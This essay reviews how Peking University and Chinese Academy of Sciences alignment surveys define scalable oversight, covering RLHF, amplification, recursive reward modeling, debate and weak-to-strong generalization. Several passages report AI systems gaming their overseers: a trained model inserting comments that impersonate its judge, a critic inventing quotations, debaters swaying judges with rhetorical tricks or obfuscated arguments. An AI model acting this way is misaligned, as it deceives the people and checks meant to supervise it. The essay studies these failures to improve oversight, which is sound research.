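# Alignment surveys from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences: how they define scalable oversight and whether they shaped later Chinese research

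## The two surveys and the supervision problem they describe

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Its usual methods rely on people to compare a model's outputs, and the developer then trains the model toward the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. With a long proof or a large program, they often can't, or checking is too expensive. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot evaluate reliably or cheaply by themselves.

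Two long surveys set out this problem for newcomers, many of them in China. A group led from Peking University posted *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* in October 2023. In June 2024, a team from the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) and the technology company Alibaba followed with *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which reviews ways to train large language models (LLMs) with as little human labelling as possible.

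Chinese groups have since published work on several of the methods that the surveys describe. The surveys may have prompted this work, but those groups could also read the English-language papers that the surveys drew on, and presumably many did. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing who wrote the surveys, what problem they passed on, and where the proposed solutions came from.

### Authors and readers

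Jiaming Ji, Tianyi Qiu, Boyuan Chen and many co-authors wrote the Peking University survey and have revised it since 2023. It covers the whole field, from training methods to governance, under four objectives abbreviated as RICE: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality.

The Peking University survey can be called a Chinese paper only with some qualification, because its author list also includes people at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Southern California and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Staff of Concordia AI are on the list too, among them Kwan Yee Ng, who describes Concordia in the recorded talk *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. So some of the team already belonged to the international AI safety community, and the survey is at least partly that community explaining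 itself to outsiders.

The authors announced *AI Alignment* in English on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. They hoped it would give a starting point to AI researchers who did not know the current work, and they asked the forum's readers to point out missing references. One reader singled out the sections on scalable oversight for their brief explanations of the main proposals. In July 2024, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024) published a Chinese version, *对齐的理论、技术与评估(Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment)*, a 21-page overview of the field in the proceedings of the Chinese National Conference on Computational Linguistics. Citation counts for the English survey will miss people who encountered the material in the Chinese version.

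Cao and colleagues seem to have written for a narrower audience, people who train language models professionally or want to. They devote four of their eight sections to methods grouped by the source of the training signal, and another to the question of why such methods work. In a footnote, they define "alignment" as post-training, meaning all the training that turns a pretrained language model into a usable assistant. A project can therefore count as alignment work in the CAS sense without having anything to do with supervising systems that outperform people.

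Only two of the CAS survey's thirteen authors, Keming Lu and Bowen Yu, list Alibaba as their affiliation. But Lu is one of three equal first authors and Yu is one of two corresponding authors, so if author positions mean what they usually do, Alibaba had between a third and a half of the role in leading the paper. Alibaba also builds its own language models, the Qwen series, so it would want cheaper training data even without the survey.

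### Learning from comparisons, and where it breaks

Both surveys build on the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. First, the developer takes a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text, and trains it further on questions paired with good human-written answers. Next, the model writes several answers to each of many new questions, annotators say which answer they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model takes a question and an answer and outputs a single score that stands in for human judgement. Finally, the first model answers many more new questions, the reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method is affordable because no person reads most of these answers.

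A formula links the scores to the annotators' choices. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, then the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the scores are 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and the chance is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible, by minimizing $-\ln P$ for the choice the annotator made. In this example, that penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, and no particular score means that an answer is true.

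If annotators cannot evaluate the answers and guess at random, each answer wins half the time, so the scores come out equal and the model learns nothing from the comparison. This wastes effort but does little harm. A bias that annotators share is worse. If 73 out of 100 prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the best-fitting reward model scores the wrong answer one point higher, and reinforcement learning pushes the model toward fluent wrong answers. Hiring another thousand annotators with the same bias only makes the estimate of that difference more precise.

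*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a broad critique of the method, treats this as a fundamental limitation. The reward model learns what people approve of, so the trained model can be rewarded for output that people rate as good but isn't. Annotators' mistakes can be correlated, and language models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, which raises their ratings. Cao and colleagues add that as models catch up with ordinary annotators, the developer has to hire increasingly expensive people to get comparisons the model can learn from, and past some point even those people judge badly.

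That point is no longer hypothetical in some fields. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, who also supplied worked solutions. A typical problem takes a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, got 49 of them right using web search and its own scripts, at an average cost of under $3. The team had initially marked several more of the model's answers wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, they found the errors were in the specialists' solutions. The corrected solutions all agreed with the model.

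Nobody trained a model on the results of this exam. If the original solutions had been used as a training signal, they would have pushed the model away from correct answers, with the backing of some of the few people qualified to check them. Errors are also relatively easy to notice in physics calculations. The team had converted every answer into numbers, so disagreements were visible and gave someone a reason to look again. A mistake in a research plan or an economic forecast would not show up this way. Even in physics, the rechecking that Chandra and colleagues describe began from disagreements, so if a specialist and the model had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to reopen the problem.

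The specialists did find their errors once they could see from the model's answers where to look, so the judge's ability depends partly on the help available. Several older proposals for scalable oversight are designed to provide such help.

### What the original papers proposed

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed scalable oversight among five practical research problems. Their running example is a robot that cleans offices. Its real goal might be to make the user happy with the result after a few hours of inspection, but no one can spend hours on every training example. The robot therefore learns from signals that are easier to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, and it can score well by hiding a mess under the rug. They suggested studying agents that see their true reward on only a small fraction of attempts but have to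 do well on all of them. Such a robot could learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a careful inspection, and then that visible dirt predicts the user's answer.

The judge in that story is competent but short of time. One remedy on the 2016 list is to train a model that predicts the reward. The reward model in RLHF does this, so RLHF is a form of scalable oversight by the 2016 definition. Later writers have increasingly used the term for a harder situation, in which the judge could not evaluate the work even with plenty of time. Both meanings are still in use. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines scalable oversight by limited resources, then counts potentially superhuman systems among the difficulties. A group that cuts its annotation costs is working on scalable oversight only in the earlier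 sense. Three papers from 2018 addressed the harder situation.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), or amplification for short. A person who cannot answer a hard question splits it into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains to produce the combined answer in one go, and the cycle repeats with copies of the improved model. The model has something to learn as long as the person and the copies together do somewhat better than the model alone.

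Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy computing tasks. One asks where a number ends up after as many as 64 applications of the same shuffle. A natural way to split that question is to ask where the number is after 32 applications and then ask again from there. The model learned the tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. The whole method depends on people being able to split up interesting real-world tasks, but a hand-written program did the splitting here, and Christiano and colleagues say outright that the experiments don't show whether people can do it.

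*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) introduced recursive reward modeling (RRM), in which the helpers instead assist the person with evaluation. The person first trains a simple agent with an ordinary reward model. That agent helps the person judge a more capable agent, which may in turn help with the next. The paper's example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so assistants summarize the plot, follow the characters' development and check the grammar, and the person rates the book using their reports. Leike and colleagues regard RRM as a version of amplification in which the model learns from rewards rather than by imitation.

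Recursive reward modeling assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" concedes that this fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, but suggests that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation. The method is also weak when the assistants helping to evaluate a novel, for example, neglect some aspect of it, because the writing agent can then do anything with that aspect. The paper leaves open whether one agent's mistakes grow larger in the training of the next, and it presents the method as a research direction with no guarantee of success.

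*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes helping a human judge by having two models argue against each other. Each model gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements to win the judge over. If the question is where to go on vacation, one model might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point where the argument stops, rather than weigh everything there is to know about the two places. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

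Irving and colleagues support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the mathematics of how hard problems are to solve. They replace the person with a program that can do only quick checks. By looking at single answers, the program can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify, but by judging a debate between perfect players it can settle everything in PSPACE, which contains NP and is probably much larger. For example, suppose one debater gives a false count of the prime numbers below some enormous limit. The count must be wrong for the lower or the upper half of the range. The opponent says which half, the first debater has to commit to a new count within it, and they keep halving the range until one number is left, which the judge can test.

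In their experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and two agents chose which pixels to reveal. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could not fake pixels, but debaters using words can make false claims, so the result provides rather little evidence about debates in language with human judges. The paper left those debates to later experiments.

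Burns and colleagues at OpenAI added weak-to-strong generalization to the list with an experiment in December 2023. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than that supervisor.

### What would count as agenda-setting

The 2016 and 2018 papers were published in English years before the first survey appeared, so a Chinese group could have taken up any of their ideas without the surveys. Agenda-setting here means that a survey led researchers to choose different questions or methods than they otherwise would have, which even a popular survey may not do.

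Shared vocabulary is the easiest sign of a survey's influence to find, but it is useful evidence only if the terms are distinctive. "Scalable oversight" is weak evidence because the term has been used since 2016. A group that organizes its work by the RICE objectives, or by the CAS survey's four sources of training signals, is much more likely to have read the corresponding survey.

Most citations show only that an author knew a paper existed. To show influence, a citation has to give the survey as a reason for doing the work. The CAS survey's introduction cites what appears to be the Peking University survey, but only as one of three references for the remark that alignment has become a hot topic. For the scalable oversight problem, Cao and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Bowman and colleagues at the American company Anthropic. These references suggest that the CAS team got the problem from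 the English-language literature.

A change in a group's research is harder to establish but more informative. Establishing it requires checking what the group published before October 2023 or June 2024, depending on the survey. If a laboratory trained reward models in 2022 and still trains them in 2025, the surveys don't explain that work. Later papers by the survey teams themselves are difficult to interpret because people tend to write surveys of subjects they already plan to work on. The survey and the later paper may both come from the same plan.

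The timing also has to fit, and no other cause should explain the work equally well. A paper that appears a few weeks after a survey was almost certainly under way before the survey came out. A Chinese paper on weak-to-strong generalization from the spring of 2024 comes after the first version of the Peking University survey, but it also comes after the OpenAI experiment, which is the more obvious trigger. The most convincing case would be a group that said a survey made it change direction, at a time when no new result, model release or funding program was pushing it that way. Researchers seldom write down why they picked a topic, so the record probably contains few such cases even if they are common.

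## Amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate in the Peking University survey

Ji, Qiu and their co-authors define scalable oversight by its goal of keeping AI systems aligned with human intent even when the systems surpass human experts. They give two reasons for needing it. The first, which corresponds to the older sense of the term, is the cost of asking people for feedback at every step of training. The second, which corresponds to the newer sense, is the difficulty of evaluating outputs such as book summaries, complex code and weather forecasts.

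*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* presents five approaches to scalable oversight and describes them as promising directions that are not yet in general use. They are RLxF (a family of feedback methods), amplification, recursive reward modeling (RRM), debate, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The next section covers weak-to-strong generalization.

### RLxF: adding AI to the feedback

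RLxF is the survey's own label for methods that keep the structure of RLHF but use any mixture of human and AI feedback, represented by the x. When the feedback comes from AI alone, the method is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). When people and AI systems provide the feedback together, Ji and colleagues call it RLHAIF.

Ji and colleagues' main example of RLAIF is constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. The developer writes a list of principles. The model answers provocative questions, criticizes its answers against the principles and rewrites them, and the developer trains it on the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and the developer fits a reward model to those comparisons and applies reinforcement learning as in RLHF. Ji and colleagues say the method made models less likely to dodge sensitive questions, as RLHF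 models often did. They also cite a 2023 comparison on summarization, in which people rated models trained on AI feedback about as highly as models trained on human feedback.

The comparison is good evidence that AI can reduce the cost of annotation, but weak evidence that it can help with tasks too difficult for people to judge. The researchers scored the comparison by having people judge the summaries, so the result shows that AI can replace annotators where annotators were already good enough.

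In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems and rewarded it only according to the verdicts of a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, which rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge, and 30% of the way through training about 90% of solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 during training. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. AI feedback alone doesn't work for long when the model being trained is stronger than the judge.

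The mixed methods come closer to the difficult version of the problem. In a 2021 OpenAI project on book summarization, the model summarized short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. A person checking one summary had to compare it only with the text it summarized, so nobody needed to read the book. But a mistake in an early summary becomes part of the source text for the next one, and a person who checks only the next one will not see it. In another experiment that Ji and colleagues cite, critiques written by a model helped people find flaws they had missed.

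The last of these experiments, by Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic in 2022, used a method called sandwiching. The researcher chooses a task on which the model is better than ordinary people in some respects but worse than experts. The ordinary people work with the model, and the experts' answers are used only to grade the result. Researchers can then study how people supervise work beyond their own ability while experts can still check the answers. Participants working with an unreliable model did much better than they did alone, and also better than the model alone. But the model was not being trained on the participants' verdicts, so it was under no pressure to exploit their mistakes in the way the Gemini model exploited its judge's.

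Ji and colleagues say that all the RLxF methods work by splitting a large problem into smaller ones. That describes book summarization well, but it is harder to see in constitutional AI, where the model mostly judges whole answers.

### The amplification and recursive reward modeling loops

The survey gives amplification as a loop with two steps. If $H$ is the person and $A_t$ is the model after $t$ rounds, then

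$$B_t = \text{Amplify}(H, A_t), \qquad A_{t+1} = \text{Distill}(B_t)$$

Here $B_t$ is the person working with many copies of the current model. This team is more capable than the person alone but slow, so distillation turns it into one fast model.

Ji and colleagues stress that distillation must use what they call narrow training, in which the developer either has the model imitate the team or rewards it for taking reasonable steps. Broad training rewards the final outcome and lets the model find its own way there. It can produce strategies no person would have thought of, but it requires the developer to specify exactly what counts as a good outcome. In amplification, new abilities are supposed to come from the team, which a person directs, and distillation only makes them faster.

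The survey illustrates amplification with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go. Playing against itself amplifies the program's current ability to choose good moves, and training on those games distills the improvement back into the program. Go is a favorable example for amplification because its rules determine who won every game. If AlphaZero picks up a bad habit, it loses games and training removes the habit. No comparable rules determine whether a research plan or a piece of policy advice is good.

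The survey also cites Gato, a single DeepMind network that learned the skills of many specialized ones, as evidence that distillation works with current methods. It acknowledges that Gato has no safe way to amplify or distill while preserving alignment. The example therefore adds little, since hardly anyone doubted that one network can copy another's skills. The 2018 experiments left open whether people can divide hard tasks into pieces they can delegate, and that is still the contested question. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, wrote that little safety research was exploring direct task decomposition as of early 2024, because breaking all problems into simple subtasks is so hard in practice.

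In the survey's notation, recursive reward modeling begins with an agent $A_0$ trained on unaided human feedback. In each later round $t$, people evaluate $A_t$ with help from $A_{t-1}$ and use those evaluations to train it, usually on a harder task.

Ji and colleagues explain this with city planning. Suppose a developer wants to train an agent to design a city. Many of a plan's faults would appear only after years of use, so a person can't score it just by looking at it. An agent that specializes in traffic can help evaluate the plan, but traffic planning is itself complicated, so training that agent requires others that assess road width, traffic flow and public transport. People can check the road-width agent's judgments, such as whether a road meets safety standards and leaves room for different kinds of transport. Ji and colleagues compare the arrangement to a corporation in which each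 level of management relies on reports from the level below.

As with the novel-writing agent, the danger is that the assistants might overlook a problem. In the city-planning example, a road could meet every standard for width and flow but still cut a school off from the homes it serves, and no agent is assigned to check for that.

The survey's discussion of RRM's weaknesses relies on Hubinger (2020), *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, which separates two requirements. Outer alignment means that the training signal rewards the right thing. Inner alignment means that a model trained on that signal pursues the right thing, rather than something else that happened to earn the same rewards. Seven of the eleven proposals combine amplification, RRM or debate with a separate safeguard, such as tools for inspecting the model's internals, so Hubinger in effect treats these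 methods as roughly half of a solution.

Ji and colleagues list several partial remedies, including collecting fresh human feedback during training, searching for inputs that the reward model scores wrongly, and asking for feedback where the model is uncertain. They see one advantage of RRM over amplification, since it needs people only to judge results, not to demonstrate how to produce them. But RRM gives up the narrow training that was supposed to make amplification safe, because an agent that learns from rewards can find its own way to get a high score.

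### Debate and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In the survey's version of debate, two agents answer a question $q$ with $a_0$ and $a_1$, then make a fixed number of statements, recorded in a transcript $T$. A judge reads the question, answers and transcript and picks a winner.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how debate could save a judge from reading a large program. One debater writes the program, and a second claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first traces through the function to defend it, and the second objects to one step, which calls a library. The first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one installed, so the judge only has to check the version number.

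The survey's pseudocode for debate ends when the judge picks a winner. In the original proposal, the verdict is a reward used to train the debaters, so a reader who learned debate from the pseudocode could easily mistake it for a way of answering questions. Ji and colleagues add to the confusion by citing a 2023 experiment by Du and colleagues as a practical example of debate, although it has several copies of a model compare and revise their answers without a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes this kind of discussion among equals, which aims to improve answers, from debate, which aims to improve supervision. A Chinese paper about "multi-agent debate" may therefore have nothing to do with scalable oversight.

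The same mix-up affects the survey's objection that debates tend to converge on a single answer whether or not it is right. The evidence comes from the experiment by Du and colleagues, so the objection applies to discussions, where it has held up fairly well. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods that use written feedback, concludes that models with shared biases tend to agree redundantly and that current discussion methods do not consistently beat simpler single-model methods.

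Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) tries to remove the system's reason to fool the supervisor, whereas the other methods try to make the supervisor stronger. It models a person and a robot as players in a game with the same reward function, $r(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world and $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the person's and the robot's actions. Only the person knows $\theta$, which describes what the person wants, so the robot has to infer it by watching and asking.

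An office robot trained this way would gain nothing by hiding dirt under the rug to get a good rating, because its goal is to have the office as the person would like it, and misleading the person would spoil its only source of information about that. But the robot needs an accurate model of how people's behavior reveals what they want. Early versions assumed that people act optimally as part of the team, which the survey calls unrealistic. *The Oversight Game* (2025) takes a related approach that also makes the person an active player. It proves that a system can learn to ask for less oversight without becoming unsafe, as long as the game meets certain structural conditions.

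### Is evaluation easier than production?

Ji and colleagues treat most of these methods as variations on one idea. They describe RLHF as recursive reward modeling (RRM) without the recursion, the RLxF methods as elementary forms of amplification without the repeated rounds, and RRM as amplification with reward modeling in place of imitation. They also cite a view of debate as a more specific kind of amplification. According to the survey, amplification, RRM and debate all depend on evaluation being easier than production and must prevent errors from accumulating. CIRL is the exception because it depends on what people's behavior reveals about their goals.

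The survey offers no measurements for the first assumption, but Elasky and colleagues provide some. They had a strong model solve programming problems and visual puzzles. In the debate condition, a second instance of the model acted as critic and said whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, which researchers call consultancy, the model that wrote the solution argued for it without a critic. They tried five pairs of models and scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

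With their main prompts, the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. The gains came mostly from judges no longer accepting wrong solutions. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the experiments, adds that the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairs. The survey's assumption therefore held even in the two pairs where debate made no measurable difference.

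Unlike the failed pairs, the successful ones had a critic that was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarizing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three successes were also the most capable pairs. Still, it makes sense that a critic can help only a judge that has less knowledge than the critic and uses the criticism.

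Kenton and colleagues found a similar gap between a critic's ability to evaluate solutions and its ability to help a judge do so. A critic trained with the correct answers learned to classify solutions accurately, but one rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent. So evaluation can be easy for the assistant and still be hard for the supervisor. Ji and colleagues write about using the evaluative abilities of AI systems as if making evaluation easy for the assistant also made it easy for the supervisor. Members of the CAS survey's team later tried to get around this problem by having people judge critiques of critiques.

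The assumption also weakens as the difference in ability grows. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who measured oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in skill, but success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger. A method that works with current models may therefore fail with later ones.

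### Do errors accumulate?

Suppose that, of the cases a model judges as the person would want after careful thought, its successor in each round of amplification or RRM gets 98% right, and nothing corrects the rest. After $n$ rounds the share of good judgements is $0.98^n$, which is about 82% after 10 rounds and 49% after 35. The 98% is assumed, but the calculation shows why a method can look excellent in any single round and still fail over many.

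Now suppose that each round also repairs a fraction $c$ of the errors it inherits. If $f_t$ is the share of good judgements after $t$ rounds, then

$$f_{t+1} = 0.98 f_t + c\,(1 - f_t)$$

and the share settles at $c/(c + 0.02)$. Repairing one inherited error in ten is enough to keep it above 83% forever. If each round repairs only one in fifty, it sinks toward 50%. What matters is whether anything in the process can find old errors, because a round that only copies its predecessor faithfully will copy the mistakes too.

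Some corrections clearly don't depend on the earlier models. People can judge a random sample of cases in every round without those models' help, though only cases that they are able to judge. Software tests and proof checkers can reject a wrong answer regardless of how the previous model rated it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* makes this point about models that criticize their own work, where external tools provide evidence that doesn't come from the model itself. The model may still misidentify which part of its work caused the failure that a tool reports.

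Adding more judges helps little when they make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tried every three-member jury from a group of five leading small language models. The best jury got 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges make mostly the same mistakes. If three judges were each right 89.5% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. The study also had models debate their verdicts in a discussion format, and no debate did better than its strongest member alone. Successive models in an amplification loop learn from each other, so their mistakes are probably even more alike.

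Errors can also compound faster than the formula suggests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes several ways long runs by AI agents go wrong. In repeated exposure, each step is another chance to fail, as in the calculation above. In contamination, the agent reuses a bad result, as when a wrong summary of chapter three goes into the summary of the whole book. In a cascade, one error causes several others. The paper covers agents carrying out tasks rather than rounds of training, but a bad judgement that enters the training data could spread in the same ways.

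Agent developers mostly deal with this by keeping runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Amplification can be kept short too, but that limits how far the model can surpass the person.

### The objections to debate

Debate needs a more specific assumption. Ji and colleagues state it as the claim that arguing for truth is easier than arguing for falsehood, but they add that this does not always hold, because the judge may not understand the concepts and the debaters may learn to manipulate the judge. As part of their evidence for the assumption, they cite a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which weaker judges became more accurate by reading debates between stronger models. In its main setting, the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't. *Training Language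 Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used the same arrangement, and the judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) assessed claims about COVID-19 without seeing the scientific articles behind them.

Debate may help in these experiments because debaters show the judge useful quotations. Elasky and colleagues note that earlier studies found a smaller benefit when the judge could see the text. A person supervising a very capable system, however, may have all the evidence and still not understand it.

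Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with human judges without relying on a hidden text. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single adviser, who argued for a right or a wrong answer, changed it little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. RLHF resembles the single-adviser setup because a person judges a model's answer with nobody arguing against it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result.

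This is probably the best evidence so far that debate helps people, but 57.6% is still a poor score on questions with two possible answers. Combining several judges and giving more weight to the confident ones raised the score to 65.3%. AI judges benefited less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance.

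Later evidence also supports the objection about manipulation. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's speeches to use a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy, without changing the facts of the case. Across 369 participants, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them. The study was too small to show which tricks worked.

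Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so typical jargon would presumably sway judges less. But training a model to debate would also select for tricks that work, and over many more attempts. Only one side used tricks in this study, however. Two trained debaters would both learn them, and the effects might partly cancel out.

Kenton and colleagues trained both sides by adding a critic to the mathematics experiment in which the model had learned to impersonate the judge. The critic earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. In early trials it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Training became stable once the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. The judge then stayed about as accurate as it had been at the start for much longer than without a critic. The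 model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Accuracy also did not collapse after the peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because nobody would know when to stop training on a task with no answer key.

Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but because it was rewarded for winning, it learned to find fault with everything. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations. The model's solutions still improved, which suggests that debate can train a model to give honest answers without making the debaters honest. Kenton and colleagues also conclude that debaters will hack the judge by default unless the rules prevent it.

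The survey warns that training might go in circles, with the debaters gaining one good property while losing another. When the researchers in this study matched debaters from different stages of training against each other, they saw no clear cycles.

It is less clear whether the critic has to learn at all. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and keeping those that scored best with a weak judge. On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge scored highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. Choosing the most effective critiques gave no measurable further improvement. A second round, in which the solution's author could reply, helped on programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, got no benefit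 from a critic that did not learn along with the model. The results may differ because real training puts much more pressure on the judge.

The most discussed theoretical objection to debate is the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many difficult claims, at least one of which is false. The honest debater may know there is a mistake but have no practical way to find it and show it to the judge. Ji and colleagues mention the problem and then a proposal called cross-examination, which lets a debater question the opponent about earlier statements. This makes it harder to be vague or inconsistent, but it doesn't help when neither debater knows where the mistake is.

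Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules to deal with this case. One debater, the prover, breaks the argument into claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each claim is to be true, without having to find the mistake. The prover then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover has hidden a mistake that neither side can find, it can't show that the estimator's doubts are unreasonable, and it loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average with not much more computation than the prover uses.

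Some good arguments also lose. The proof that an honest prover can win requires a stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. If an argument has 100 independent steps that all have to be right, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99% instead of 100%, the probability of the whole drops to 37%. To win, the prover has to divide the argument differently, perhaps with several lines of support for each conclusion. When no stable version exists, the argument loses even if it is true. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, and three of the authors found and fixed the error. The corrected result answers the objection for stable arguments, but it is not yet known how many real arguments are stable.

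The last objection is that people don't have time to judge every debate, such as when each action of a robot needs its own debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) partly addresses this by proving that a judge needs to inspect only a very small part of the transcript, even for complex problems. But the proof is about the number of bits an ideal judge reads, and a person might need a lot of context to understand even one bit. The proof also doesn't reduce the number of debates people must judge. For that, Ji and colleagues suggest training a model to predict people's verdicts, which brings back an AI judge and the risk that the debaters will learn to exploit it.

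### When evaluation is not easier

Ji and colleagues turn to weak-to-strong generalization for tasks that are at least as hard to evaluate as to perform, so that splitting the task up and getting help from AI will not produce a reliable signal. In the OpenAI experiment they describe, a weak model learned a task from correct answers and then labelled new examples, and a strong model trained on those imperfect labels. The hope is that the strong model already has the ability and the weak labels only need to bring it out. The strong model outperformed its supervisor in language classification, chess puzzles and predicting which answers people prefer, but it fell short of a strong model trained on correct answers.

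This part of the survey can't have been in the first version, which came out two months before the OpenAI experiment. Ji and colleagues are also most open here about not being able to check the result. If people don't know the right answers, they can't tell whether the strong model has gone beyond its supervisor's mistakes or learned to repeat them.

The survey therefore suggests combining weak-to-strong generalization with the other methods. It cites a framework from the Peking University group itself, in which an additional model amplifies the weaker supervisor. Jan Leike, the lead author of the 2018 paper on recursive reward modeling, suggests that people split a task into its smallest parts and supervise those parts with help from a reward model trained through weak-to-strong generalization. That could work when the parts are hard to judge, but someone still has to be able to divide the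 task.

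## How the Chinese Academy of Sciences survey recasts oversight as a search for automated training signals

Most methods in *AI Alignment* are meant to help a person judge work that is too hard to judge alone. Cao and colleagues start from the same difficulty but look for a substitute for the person. In what they call automated alignment, training signals come mostly from models or environments instead of human annotators.

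Developers pay annotators to write answers to instructions and to judge which of several answers is best. As models become more capable, useful data of both kinds costs more and improves them less. Cao and colleagues therefore see the crucial task as finding a signal that can replace human preferences and stay useful as models get stronger.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences survey calls human oversight crucial for keeping systems within ethical and social limits, and it doesn't propose removing people entirely. But it says little about what the remaining people would check, or how they would notice that an automated signal had gone wrong. A team can make a lot of progress on finding signals without answering either question.

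### Alignment as rising helpfulness

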